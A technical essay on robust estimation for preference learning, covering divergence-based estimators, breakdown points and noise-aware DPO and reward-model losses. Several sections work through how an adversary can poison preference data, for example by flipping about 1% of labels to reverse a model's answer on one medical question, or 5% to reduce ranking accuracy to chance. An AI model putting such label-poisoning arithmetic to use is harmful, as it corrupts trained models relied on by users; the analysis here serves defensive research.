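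One test of minimum Hellinger estimation used 50 samples of 50 standard normal readings, first clean and then with five readings in each sample replaced by the value 3. On the clean samples, the Hellinger estimate with a kernel width of 0.3 had a standard deviation of 0.1466, compared with 0.1442 for the mean, which makes it about 97% efficient. On the contaminated samples, it averaged 0.177, compared with 0.306 for the mean, when the true value was 0. A Huber estimate with nearly the same bias (0.179) was only 91% efficient on clean data, though it varied slightly less than the Hellinger estimate on contaminated data.

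The Hellinger estimate had more than half the bias of the mean when the bad readings were only three standard deviations out. When Basu and Lindsay moved the bad readings outward, their effect on the Hellinger estimate had practically disappeared by the value 7, even though readings there shift the mean by about 0.7. Moderate errors are therefore more harmful to this method than extreme ones. A wider kernel increases the bias from moderate errors because it brings the estimate closer to maximum likelihood. At a width of 0.9, the bias was 0.262.

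### Avoiding the density estimate

Density estimation is awkward in practice. Ghosh and Basu (2016) list the choice of kernel width, the running time, trouble at the boundaries of the data and poor convergence in high dimensions. The density power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, avoids all of this. For a data density g and a model density f it is

∫ [f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) f^α g + (1/α) g^(1+α)],

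with a tuning value α > 0. The last term doesn't involve θ. The middle term contains g only to the first power, so an average over the observations can replace it, and the estimate minimises

∫ f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) · (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ)^α.

*Testing Composite Hypothesis based on the Density Power Divergence* (2014) contrasts this linear term with the square root of the density in the Hellinger distance, for which no such replacement exists. The paper also attributes the method's robustness to its estimating equation, where each observation's likelihood contribution is weighted by f(Xᵢ)^α, so observations that are improbable under the model count for less. As α approaches 0, the weights become equal and the method becomes maximum likelihood. At α = 1, the method minimises the squared distance between the two densities.

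These weights also change the treatment of good observations, so first-order efficiency is lost. For a normal mean with known spread, the efficiency is

[(1 + 2α)/(1 + α)²]^(3/2),

which is 98.8% at α = 0.1, 83.8% at 0.5 and 65.0% at 1. According to Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, the inventors of the method considered values above 1 unacceptably inefficient. The breakdown point is 50% at every positive α if the bad data come from a shifted copy of the same normal distribution. It would be a mistake to conclude that α = 0.1 buys full protection for 1.2% of efficiency. At that setting, a reading three standard deviations out keeps 64% of the weight of a central reading, against 11% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 1.

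The loss of efficiency also depends on the model. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) applies the method to life tests in which engineers inspect products at intervals and record how many have failed. For the logarithms of the two failure rates in its main example, the efficiencies are 99.6% and 99.8% at α = 0.2, and 91.6% and 95.6% at α = 1. The 65% figure for a normal mean therefore doesn't carry over to choices between two options, which need their own calculation.

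### The lowest variance for a required breakdown point

With so many divergences available, one would like to know which is the most efficient at a given level of protection. Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, address this for a family with two exponents α and β and an increasing function h:

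h(∫f^(α+β)) / [β(α + β)] + h(∫g^(α+β)) / [α(α + β)] − h(∫f^α g^β) / (αβ).

(This β is not the penalty in DPO.) Setting β = 1 and h(x) = x gives the density power divergence, up to a constant factor. Setting α = β = 1/2 gives the minimum Hellinger estimate for any valid h.

Roy and colleagues hold α and β fixed and look for the h with the smallest worst-case variance among those that guarantee a breakdown point of at least ε*. Their answer is h(x) = (x^φ − 1)/φ with

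φ* = −log(1 + β/α) / [β log(1 − ε*)].

The informal version in their introduction omits the minus sign when β > 0, but the formal theorem includes it. Since log(1 − ε*) is negative, the informal version would make φ* negative, which the family doesn't allow. For α = β = 1, a required breakdown point of 50% gives φ* = 1, the density power divergence itself, and 25% gives φ* = 2.41.

The variance formula has a more serious problem. The variance should equal the average squared influence function, as in the earlier comparison of mean and median. The influence function that Roy and colleagues derive has two terms, but their variance formula omits the one involving the second derivative of h. As a result, in their own example, the scale of a gamma distribution with shape 2, they list variances as low as 0.047 where the information bound is 0.5.

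The missing term makes a large difference in a simpler case, estimating the scale of an exponential distribution with α = β = 1 and a required breakdown point of 25%. The published formula gives a variance of 0.68, which is impossible because the lower bound is 1. With the term restored, the variance is 1.66, an efficiency of 60%, compared with 51% for the density power divergence. Accepting a lower breakdown point therefore increases efficiency in this example, but by much less than the published formula implies. It remains to be shown that φ* is still optimal in general once the variance is corrected.

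Even a corrected theorem wouldn't show that every robust estimator must lose efficiency. The theorem fixes α and β in advance, and Roy and colleagues point out that the Hellinger distance, a member of the family, combines full efficiency with a 50% breakdown point in some settings. For a normal mean, the variance doesn't depend on h, so there is nothing to optimise.

The conditions on the bad data exclude preference labels. They require the contaminating distribution to move to a region where the true distribution, and the model at every moderate parameter value, put almost no probability. A discrete model can meet this requirement only if it has infinitely many outcomes, and a preference label has only two.

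### One label per comparison

Another obstacle, besides the number of outcomes, is that the efficiency of the Hellinger distance depends on observed frequencies converging as data accumulate. In a typical preference dataset, annotators compare the answers to a given prompt only once, so the observed shares are 1 for the answer marked better and 0 for the other. If the model's margin is m, the residuals are 1/σ(m) − 1 = exp(−m) for the answer marked better and −1 for the other. For a margin of 1, they are 0.37 and −1. More prompts add residuals of this size without shrinking the existing ones, so the approximation A(δ) ≈ δ never becomes accurate.

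What happens if a developer minimises the Hellinger distance anyway, one label at a time? The squared distance between the shares (1, 0) and the probabilities (σ(m), σ(−m)) is

(1 − √σ(m))² + σ(−m) = 2 − 2√σ(m).

Let p = σ(m₀) be the true probability that the better answer wins, and let q = σ(m) be the model's. Minimising the average distance means maximising

p√q + (1 − p)√(1 − q).

The derivative is zero where p/√q = (1 − p)/√(1 − q), which rearranges to

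q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]².

The fitted odds are the square of the true odds. Since the margin is the logarithm of the odds, the fit converges to twice the true margin, m = 2m₀. If the true margin is 1, the fitted margin is 2, and the model gives the better answer an 88% chance of winning when the true chance is 73%. With reliable frequencies, we would maximise √p√q + √(1 − p)√(1 − q), which has its maximum at q = p. With a single label, the observed frequency is 1 or 0, so taking its square root changes nothing, and it averages to p instead of √p.

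Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal that the margins are doubled. Changing the loss to 2 − 2√σ(2m) repairs this by moving the minimum back to the true margin. The change restores Fisher consistency but not efficiency. Relative to the log loss's weights, the repaired loss gives a clean comparison with a margin of 3 about 7% of the weight it gives a near-tie. The log loss's weights minimise the variance, so the repaired loss gives less precise estimates whenever true margins differ across comparisons.

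Hooker and Vidyashankar (2011), in *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities*, replace the likelihood in Bayesian inference with a disparity and conjecture that no disparity that is additive in the data can give both robustness and efficiency. The usual losses for reward models and DPO are additive in this way, with one term per comparison. The conjecture concerns Bayesian posteriors, so it doesn't directly establish a limit for preference losses, but the repaired Hellinger loss is consistent with it. The density power divergence is linear in the observed shares, so it can use single labels without doubling the margin, but it also gives up some efficiency.

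### Borrowing labels from similar comparisons

If no comparison has enough labels of its own, one could pool the labels of similar ones. *Consistency, efficiency and robustness of conditional disparity methods* (Hooker, 2016) develops this idea for regression. The method estimates the distribution of the response at each setting of the predictors, giving nearby observations more weight than distant ones, then averages the disparity between that estimate and the model over the settings. Hooker proved that the estimates are robust to outlying responses and that, when the model is correct, their limiting variance is the one given by the information matrix. For preference data, the equivalent would be to take the comparisons closest to a given one in some numerical representation of the texts and compare the share of their labels that favour the first answer with the model's probability.

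Neighbours are hard to find in high dimensions. If 100,000 comparisons are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube with sides of 0.2 contains on average about 4,000 of them in two dimensions, 32 in five and 0.01 in ten, where it is nearly always empty. To contain 100 comparisons, the smaller cube would need sides of 0.50 in ten dimensions and 0.99 in 1,000, and a neighbourhood that covers almost the whole range no longer groups similar cases. Language models represent texts with thousands of numbers. The data may occupy a much smaller part of that space, which would help, but the method would then depend on finding that part.

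Hooker's theory has the same limitation, because the bias of kernel estimates in more than one dimension can shrink more slowly than 1/√n. In large samples the bias then outweighs the random error, and the efficiency result loses its practical value. Hooker shows that suitable centring removes this bias in special cases and that the bootstrap, which re-estimates the model on resampled data, can reduce it. The general theory also requires predictors to lie within a bounded region and the data to have a minimum density everywhere in it. Prompts and answers are unlikely to meet the density requirement. Computation is a smaller concern, although the method took about ten times as long as maximum likelihood in Hooker's simulations.

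A developer could instead pay for hundreds of labels on every pair. The observed frequencies would then be reliable, but they would include the flipped labels. At a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, the excess of labels for the worse answer gives a residual of 1.9 relative to the true probability, and the Hellinger distance reduces this only to 1.4. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can match the observed frequencies exactly, so all its residuals are zero and every disparity gives the same shrunken margin as the log loss. Disparities protect strongly against bad observations to which the model assigns almost no probability, but a flipped label records a choice that some careful annotators would have made anyway.

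## What can break when each observation is only a choice between two answers?

An annotator choosing between two answers can do no worse than mark the wrong one, whereas a numerical entry can be wrong by any amount, as when a clerk enters 460 instead of 4.6. A few wrong labels can still do great damage if the texts being compared are unusual, because those labels then strongly influence the model. An adversary can also do damage by concentrating many ordinary reversals on one question. The classical definition of breakdown needs replacing because it requires an estimate to move towards infinity, which neither kind of damage has to cause.

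### Bad comparisons push the weights to zero

In a linear reward model, the margin is w′d, where w holds the weights and d is the difference between the two answers' features. Fitting w with the log loss is logistic regression. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) studied how adding m arbitrary observations to n clean ones affects this fit.

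They proved that the weights stay bounded. At w = 0 every observation has a loss of log 2, so the total loss over n clean and m added observations is (n + m) log 2, whatever the added observations are. If no w classifies all the clean observations correctly, any sufficiently large w misclassifies at least one of them so badly that its loss alone exceeds this total. The weights that minimize the total loss therefore can't be that large.

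The weights can, however, go to zero. For each predictor, the adversary adds two observations with the same enormous value of that predictor and opposite labels. Unless the weights are tiny, at least one of these observations has a larger loss than the whole dataset has at w = 0. Two bad observations per predictor are enough, however large n is, so the breakdown point tends to zero as n grows. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the breakdown point is at most 2%. Croux and colleagues add that this collapse is harder to detect than an explosion, because the standard errors don't explode.

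A single feature is enough to see the mechanism. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons one answer exceeds the other by 1 on this feature, and that it wins 731 times, which gives a weight of 1. Now add one comparison with a difference of 100 in which the answer with the higher value loses. The weight drops to 0.54. With a difference of 462 it drops to 0. If the added comparisons also have a difference of 1, the same collapse takes 462 of them. The danger comes from a wrong label combined with extreme features. (A correct label on an extreme comparison does almost no harm.)

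Croux and colleagues found the same effect in a classic dataset of 39 trials relating the constriction of blood vessels in the skin to the volume and rate of a breath. One distant, wrongly labelled observation pulled both slopes towards zero, and the share of correct classifications was close to 50%. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) showed that adding 5 and then 10 outliers flattened a fitted curve. They then added 999 irrelevant predictors and a penalty that sets small weights to zero. As the outliers accumulated, the weight of the one relevant predictor shrank to a size similar to those of the irrelevant predictors. A fit that minimised the squared difference between label and predicted probability hardly changed.

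An adversary who replaces observations instead of adding them can send the weights to infinity. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the adversary would replace the 269 that the stronger answer lost. All labels then agree, so a larger weight always lowers the loss. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Christmann that the number of replacements needed depends only on the data, whichever reasonable estimator one uses, so it can't be used to distinguish a robust method from a fragile one. The number is even less useful for a neural network that can fit every clean label, because no finite weights minimize the log loss even before anyone corrupts the data.

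### Random flips shrink margins

Recall that random flips at a rate ε turn a win probability of σ(m) into ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m). This differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(σ(m) − 1/2), which has the same sign as m for every ε below one half. A model that fits each pair separately therefore still orders the pair correctly, with a margin of

log {[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)] / [1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)σ(m)]}.

For ε = 0.2 and m = 3, the win probability falls from 0.953 to 0.772, and the fitted margin is 1.22. At this ε, even an answer that should always win does so at most 80% of the time, so no fitted margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

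| True margin | Fitted, ε = 0.1 | Fitted, ε = 0.2 | Fitted, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Small margins shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their original size. A developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to identify the better answer in a close pair as reliably as with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

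A reward model doesn't fit each pair separately, though. It gives each answer one score, and then random flips can change the order even with unlimited data. Suppose four answers W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only W with X, W with Z, and Y with Z. Clean labels recover all four scores. At ε = 0.2 the fit puts X 0.99 below W, Y 0.99 above Z, and W 1.38 above Z. With Z at 0, that gives X a score of 0.39 and Y a score of 0.99. The model now prefers Y to X, which is truly 2 points better. Nobody compared X with Y directly, and the large gap between W and Z, which should have separated them, shrank far more than the small ones. (A loss that builds the flip rate into the model can undo this if the assumed rate is right.)

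### Chosen flips reverse preferences

If an answer truly wins 60% of its comparisons, flipping a random 10% of them lowers its win rate to 58%. An adversary who flips only comparisons the answer won can lower it to 50% with the same number of flips. In general, if an answer wins with probability p, an adversary can force a tie by flipping a share p − 1/2 of its comparisons, and one more flip puts the other answer ahead.

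The adversary can change the majority answer to one question by corrupting a small share of the dataset. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern one medical question. Even if the honest annotators were unanimous, flipping 1,001 labels, just over 1% of the total, would reverse the majority. If the honest majority was 73%, 461 flips would be enough. A model that got this question wrong every time would lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy across the dataset.

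No loss can prevent this if the other 98% of the data are unrelated to the question, because the corrupted labels are then identical to those that honest annotators with the opposite preference would give. A robust loss can help only when other comparisons share parameters with the corrupted ones and lead the model to predict the right answer.

### The constant that never breaks

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, doubt that breakdown points mean much in problems of this kind. For the centre of a sample, the 50% limit comes from equivariance, the requirement that shifting all the readings shifts the estimate by the same amount. If an adversary shifts half the readings by a huge amount, nothing in the data shows which half is original, so an equivariant estimate must break down in one of the two cases. In logistic regression, the corresponding operations are recoding the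 predictors and swapping the two labels. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every weight, and swapping them again restores the original data. Repeated swaps therefore never drive the weights to infinity, and the argument for a limit fails.

As a result, an estimator that returns zero for every dataset satisfies all the symmetry conditions and has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather also construct a less trivial estimator, which minimises the squared difference between label and predicted probability plus a small penalty on the linear score. Its breakdown point is 1 − k/n for k predictors. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (Werner, 2021) proves that in linear ranking models, any penalty that grows without limit keeps the weights finite under every contamination. The same holds for reward models with weight decay. The average log loss at w = 0 is log 2, so with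 a penalty of λ‖w‖² the minimum satisfies ‖w‖² ≤ (log 2)/λ, whatever the labels are. Such a model never breaks down by the classical definition, although it may order every pair wrongly.

Several statisticians replied in the same journal. Rousseeuw agreed that equivariance is important for obtaining nontrivial limits. Hampel answered that equivariance had never been part of his definition of the breakdown point, which he thought should be a flexible tool adapted to specific problems. Xuming He tends to suspect that people who report a breakdown point of 1 are misusing the notion. He finds it reasonable to say that a classification tree has broken down when it does no better than a random guess.

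Others proposed new definitions of breakdown. Tyler suggested that a statistic breaks down when bad data can push it to the boundary of its possible values. Under this definition, a constant has a breakdown point of 0. Genton and Lucas consider an estimator broken down when it no longer provides useful information about the clean data, even if it moves to the centre of the parameter space. Logistic weights that collapse to zero have broken down in this sense.

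In the *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Davies and Gather object that a fixed value need not be a disaster, because the harm depends on how far it is from the truth. If the law forced German insurers to assume a male life expectancy of 75, they would notice the effect but survive, whereas 65 would ruin them. Davies and Gather also doubt that every large change should be called a breakdown. Moving 14 of 20 points, one at a time, took a rank correlation from −0.33 to 1, and every intermediate value was reasonable for its sample. The median of 20 readings, by contrast, stays near its old value for nine moves and jumps on the tenth.

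Win rates change as gradually as that correlation, and only the order of the two answers changes abruptly. For a reward model, Genton and Lucas have the stronger argument about constants, since a model that scores all answers equally can't rank them. But Davies and Gather are right that distance matters, because a reversed ranking is worse than none. If no good definition of breakdown is available, Davies and Gather recommend comparing estimators directly by their bias.

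A limit of one half returns if the estimate has to name a better answer. In their *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* (2006), Davies and Gather define breakdown as the point where an estimate can no longer be defined, and derive a limit of (k − 1)/k when the symmetry consists of k operations. For directional data k is 2, so the limit is 1/2. The idea also applies to preference labels. Once every comparison occurs equally often with either label, swapping the labels changes nothing, and a method that treats the two answers alike has no basis for preferring one. Reaching that point requires changing half of the labels if the honest labels are unanimous, but only 10% of them if the better answer wins 60% of the time.

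### A bound for discrete responses

Valdora and Yohai (2026), in *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, measure how extreme a discrete response is under a generalised linear model, a family that includes logistic regression and models for counts. Their method takes the probability of a response at or below the observed one, subtracts half the probability of the observed one, and converts the result to the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. It then applies a bounded loss to that quantile, with a correction for Fisher consistency. Before the correction, a label to which the model gave a 1% chance is treated like a reading 2.6 standard deviations from the centre, and a label with a 0.01% chance like a reading 3.9 standard deviations away.

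Their lower bound for the breakdown point is

(1 − P₀ − R)/(2 − P₀ − R),

where P₀ is the probability of a zero response and R is the average loss at the true parameters. For counts, the bound is near 50% when zeros are rare and falls to zero as they become common. If most responses are already zero, a few more can make the good non-zero ones look like outliers.

Valdora and Yohai also apply the formula to logistic regression, but it can't be right there. Which answer counts as 0 is arbitrary, so a dataset with hardly any zeros should be as fragile as one with hardly any ones. The problem is visible in their more general theorem, which takes, for each response, the smaller of the two losses that result when the model's parameter goes to either extreme. With only two labels, one extreme always predicts the observed label with certainty, so the smaller loss is always zero and the theorem guarantees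 nothing. Their definition of breakdown also counts only weights that go to infinity, so it would miss the collapse to zero.

In simulations with 100 observations and five predictors, maximum likelihood had 1.11 times the mean squared error of the new method on clean data. The new method can have this advantage in small samples, where maximum likelihood tends to exaggerate logistic weights, but the advantage can't persist in large ones. With ten added outliers, the older robust methods had a slightly lower maximum error, but the new method did better against the most extreme outliers.

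### How much damage for how many labels

Rankings raise the same difficulty as preference labels, because no ranking is infinitely far from another. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the breakdown point with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of the data that an adversary must change to move the result by at least a distance δ. They measure this distance as the share of item pairs whose order changes.

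Goibert and colleagues apply this to the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs on average. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs. The median is very robust when nearly everyone submits the same ranking, but very fragile when all rankings are about equally common. If the votes are split between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items, a tiny change reverses those two, but a much larger one is needed to disturb the rest. They get better protection by merging similar items into ties, and report no loss of precision.

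A breakdown function for preference data is easy to calculate if the model fits each group of comparisons separately. Suppose a dataset has four equally large groups in which the better answer truly wins 55%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the time. The adversary starts with the groups where the win rate is closest to 50%, and reversing the preference in each group takes slightly more than the share of labels shown.

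| True win rate | Labels to reverse, as a share of the dataset | Running total | Pairs then in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 25% |
| 65% | 3.75% | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 11.25% | 23.75% | 100% |

So flipping a well-chosen 5% of the labels reduces the model's accuracy to chance, whereas random flips at any rate below 50% would leave all four groups in the right order.

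### Definitions for a reward network

A neural network's weights are a poor basis for measuring breakdown, just as they are for measuring efficiency. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, define breakdown by the network's predictions instead. For networks that predict a number, they prove a breakdown point of 50% for training with the density power divergence and zero for least squares. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, compared robust and ordinary losses experimentally, using the error on new data and a proxy for how often training broke down. Both works concern numerical responses that can be arbitrarily large, whereas the prediction that matters for choices between two answers is how the network orders them.

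Linear models already have definitions of breakdown based on order. Werner's 2021 paper describes one by Zhao and colleagues, under which a classifier breaks down when its weights are at least 90 degrees away from the true ones. If the feature differences are spread evenly across all directions, a reward model at 90 degrees misorders half of all pairs. Werner considers a full reversal worse than random guessing and so defines breakdown for rankings as the reversal of every non-zero weight.

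For a network, the corresponding quantity is the share of held-out pairs that it orders correctly. Let D be the clean training set and D′ any version of it in which an adversary has changed at most a share ε of the labels. Let A(D′) be the held-out share after training on D′, with ties counted as half. The ordering breakdown point for a threshold a is then

min {ε : min over D′ of A(D′) ≤ a}.

With a = 1/2, breakdown means the model does no better than a coin toss, and a constant reward model has a breakdown point of zero, as it should. Computing the breakdown point at higher thresholds as well gives a breakdown function. To catch an attack on a single topic, a developer has to calculate A for each topic and use the lowest value.

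A second definition uses the quality of the policy. Let V(D′) be the average true quality of the answers from a policy trained on D′, and V₀ the quality of the reference model's answers. The policy breakdown point is

min {ε : min over D′ of V(D′) ≤ V₀},

the smallest share of bad labels at which preference training brings no improvement.

The two definitions can give very different results. In the dataset with four groups, we can measure quality by the true reward and compare a policy that always picks the higher-scored answer with one that picks at random. The attack that misorders half of the pairs by corrupting 5% of the labels affects only close calls, so the policy keeps 68% of its advantage over random choice. An adversary who wants to ruin the policy would attack the clearest cases instead. Reversing the order of seven eighths of the pairs in the group with a 95% win rate requires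 corrupting about 9.8% of all labels. This eliminates the policy's advantage, although the model still orders 78% of all pairs correctly.

Both definitions depend on which corruptions the adversary may use, so we can infer little about flips the adversary chooses from a breakdown point for random flips. Both also require held-out judgments that don't share the errors of the training labels. If annotators overrate length in both sets, a model that has learned to prefer long answers looks accurate. Finally, nobody can search all possible corruptions of a large dataset. If an attack succeeds by corrupting 5% of the labels, the breakdown point is at most 5%. A failed attack doesn't rule out a breakdown point that low, because a better attack might have worked.

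## What do losses built on an assumed flip rate or a worst case do to clean data?

A developer who suspects that a tenth of the labels are wrong can use a loss that assumes a flip rate of 0.1. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a common training library, describes two DPO losses of this kind, each with a flip probability between 0 and 0.5 that the developer sets. If the data is clean, any setting above zero overestimates the flip rate. Other losses don't assume a rate and instead train the model against the worst-case labels within some distance of the observed ones.

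### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Let c be the assumed flip rate, as opposed to the true rate ε. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, mixes the log loss for the recorded label with the log loss for its reverse:

(1 − c)L(m) + cL(−m) = L(m) + cm.

The right-hand side follows from L(−m) = L(m) + m, so smoothing adds a penalty of c per unit of margin to the log loss. This lowers a comparison's weight from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − c, which is negative once σ(m) exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.1, training therefore pushes margins above 2.2 back down.

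If the labels are clean and the better answer wins with probability p, smoothing with an assumed flip rate c makes the fitted probability converge to c + (1 − 2c)p. With c = 0.1, a preference of 0.7 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.82. Random flips at rate ε give the same formula with ε in place of c, so smoothing shrinks clean preferences toward 0.5 exactly as real flips would. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, smoothing shrinks the preferences a second time. The flips turn 0.9 into 0.82, and the loss then turns 0.82 into 0.76.

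Like real flips, smoothing preserves the order within each pair when the model fits pairs separately, but it can change the order when each answer has a single score. In the earlier example with answers W, X, Y and Z, smoothing with c = 0.2 wrongly ranks Y above X even though the labels are clean.

Smoothing can still be useful on clean data. When each pair has a single label and the network can fit every label, the log loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Smoothing gives the margins a finite target, log[(1 − c)/c], and the benefit of limiting overconfidence this way may outweigh the bias.

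Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the adjustment. Their robust DPO loss is

[(1 − c)L(m) − cL(−m)]/(1 − 2c) = L(m) − cm/(1 − 2c).

The unbiased loss rewards a larger margin instead of penalizing it. If the assumed flip rate c equals the true rate, this reward cancels the effect of the flips, and the expected loss on the flipped labels equals the log loss on the clean ones, which is why the loss is called "unbiased". Its gradient weight at margin m is σ(−m) + c/(1 − 2c), which for c = 0.1 never falls below 0.125.

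Clean data contain no flips to cancel, so the correction overshoots. The fitted probability converges to (p − c)/(1 − 2c). With an assumed flip rate of c = 0.1, this turns 0.7 into 0.75 and 0.9 into 1, which corresponds to an infinite margin. For p above 0.9, the loss has no minimum because it decreases without limit as the margin grows. In DPO, an infinite margin means that the policy gives the losing answer no probability relative to the winner, however large β is. With one label per pair, the observed share is always 1, so the problem affects every pair that the network can fit separately. Margins also grow under the log loss in that case, but the gradient that increases them fades to zero. Under the correction it doesn't, so training has to stop early or restrain the margins in some other way.

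A third option is to use the exact probability of the recorded label under random flips:

−log[c + (1 − 2c)σ(m)].

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the smoothing loss is an upper bound on this one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same loss, up to a constant, for both reward models and DPO. If the model fits pairs separately, it converges to the same probabilities as the unbiased correction. Its weight, though, is

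(1 − 2c)σ(m)σ(−m)/[c + (1 − 2c)σ(m)],

which goes to zero for large margins of either sign. In the terms of robust statistics, this loss is redescending. The table gives the weights for c = 0.1.

| Margin m | Log loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 | 0.050 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.430 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
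| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 | 0.006 |

Wang and colleagues argue that developers needn't know the flip rate, because assuming too high a rate does no harm. Their proof assumes that the better answer would always win if no labels were flipped. The right margin is then infinite, so the loss can't overshoot it. Under Bradley-Terry, honest annotators disagree and the right margin is finite. With clean labels and an assumed rate of 0.3 or more, the loss overshoots that margin and turns a 70% preference into a certainty. Wang and colleagues also prove that their loss is "classification-calibrated", a property they equate with Fisher consistency, but this guarantees only the right order for each pair. Fisher consistency in the stricter sense used here also requires the right margin, and on clean data none of the three losses is Fisher consistent in this sense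 unless c = 0.

### The cost of the noise and the cost of the loss

Labels that may have been flipped carry less information than clean ones, and no loss function can restore it. The Fisher information of a label is the reciprocal of the lowest variance per label with which anyone could estimate the margin. For a near-tie, it falls from 1/4 to (1 − 2ε)²/4 when labels are flipped at rate ε, which leaves 64% of the information at a flip rate of 0.1 and 36% at 0.2. The reduction is larger for clear preferences, with only 9% remaining at a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 0.2. Clean data keep all of their information, so any precision a developer loses on them is due to the loss function.

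A small linear model shows both costs. It has one feature, on which the two answers differ by 1 in half of the comparisons and by 3 in the other half, and the true weight is 1. With unlimited data and c = 0.1, the fitted weight converges to these values:

| Loss | Clean labels | 10% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 0.64 |
| Label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Exact likelihood | 1.51 | 1 |
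| Unbiased correction | 4.25 | 1 |

The exact likelihood and the unbiased correction are Fisher consistent when the assumption about flips is right. A wrong assumption does a lot of harm, especially to the correction, which has no finite minimum on these clean data if the assumed rate is above 10.3%. Every weight in the table is positive, so all the fitted models order all pairs correctly. Held-out accuracy therefore couldn't distinguish them, but policies trained on their rewards would differ a great deal.

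In the same model with clean labels, the log loss's estimate of the weight has a variance of 3.3 when multiplied by the number of comparisons. When a tenth of the labels are flipped, the exact likelihood with the correct c attains the lowest possible variance, 9.4 on the same scale. The unbiased correction has a variance of 11.0, an efficiency of 85%. So the flips multiply the variance by 2.8, and using the correction instead of the exact likelihood multiplies it by a further 1.2.

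In simulations with several features, Luo and colleagues found that two losses that assumed a positive flip rate estimated the weights less accurately than the log loss when there were no flips. The relative error was 0.162 for the log loss, 0.311 for the exact likelihood and 0.445 for the unbiased correction. Most of the difference is probably in the size of the weights, since the log loss and the correction had the same average error in direction on data with random flips.

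For the correction with a known flip rate, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound. They consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in K features, trained on n comparisons that cover all the features. With high probability, the error in the parameters is at most a constant times

[1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(K/n).

Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted margins. It is 0.25 if all pairs are ties and 0.045 if margins can reach 3. The bound on the shortfall in the policy's reward depends on ε in the same way. Keeping the bound constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which matches the loss of information near a tie.

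The bound requires c = ε, so it doesn't cover clean data with a positive c. At ε = 0 it requires c = 0, which makes the robust loss the same as DPO. For neural networks, the theorem also includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing c by cross-validation, but held-out accuracy is a weak guide for that choice because c mainly affects the size of the margins.

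### Flip rates that vary between comparisons

A single flip rate treats an obvious comparison and a confusing one alike. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison its own rate:

εₓ = σ(ω′h + ω₀),

where h is a list of features and the weights ω come from training. The features are the average length of the two answers and the difference in length, how probable the language model finds the answers, and the rewards that DPO implies for them, again as an average and an absolute difference. None of them depends on which answer the annotator chose. The method, flipping-aware DPO, inserts εₓ into the exact likelihood and alternates between updating the flip model and the language model, after a warm-up phase for the flip model.

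A comparison with an estimated flip rate of zero keeps its ordinary DPO weight. At a rate of 0.5 the weight is zero, and above 0.5 it becomes negative, so training favours the answer the annotator rejected. On clean data, the method would therefore lose almost no accuracy if the estimated flip rates were all close to zero.

Labels identify only the combined probability εₓ + (1 − 2εₓ)p. An answer that wins 70% of similar comparisons may have a true win probability of 0.7 with no flips, 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.25, or 1 with a flip rate of 0.3. More data doesn't distinguish these cases unless the flip model and the reward model are restricted by assumptions that happen to be true. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the clean solution if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model converges if the preference probabilities are right. Neither theorem shows that the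 two can be learned together.

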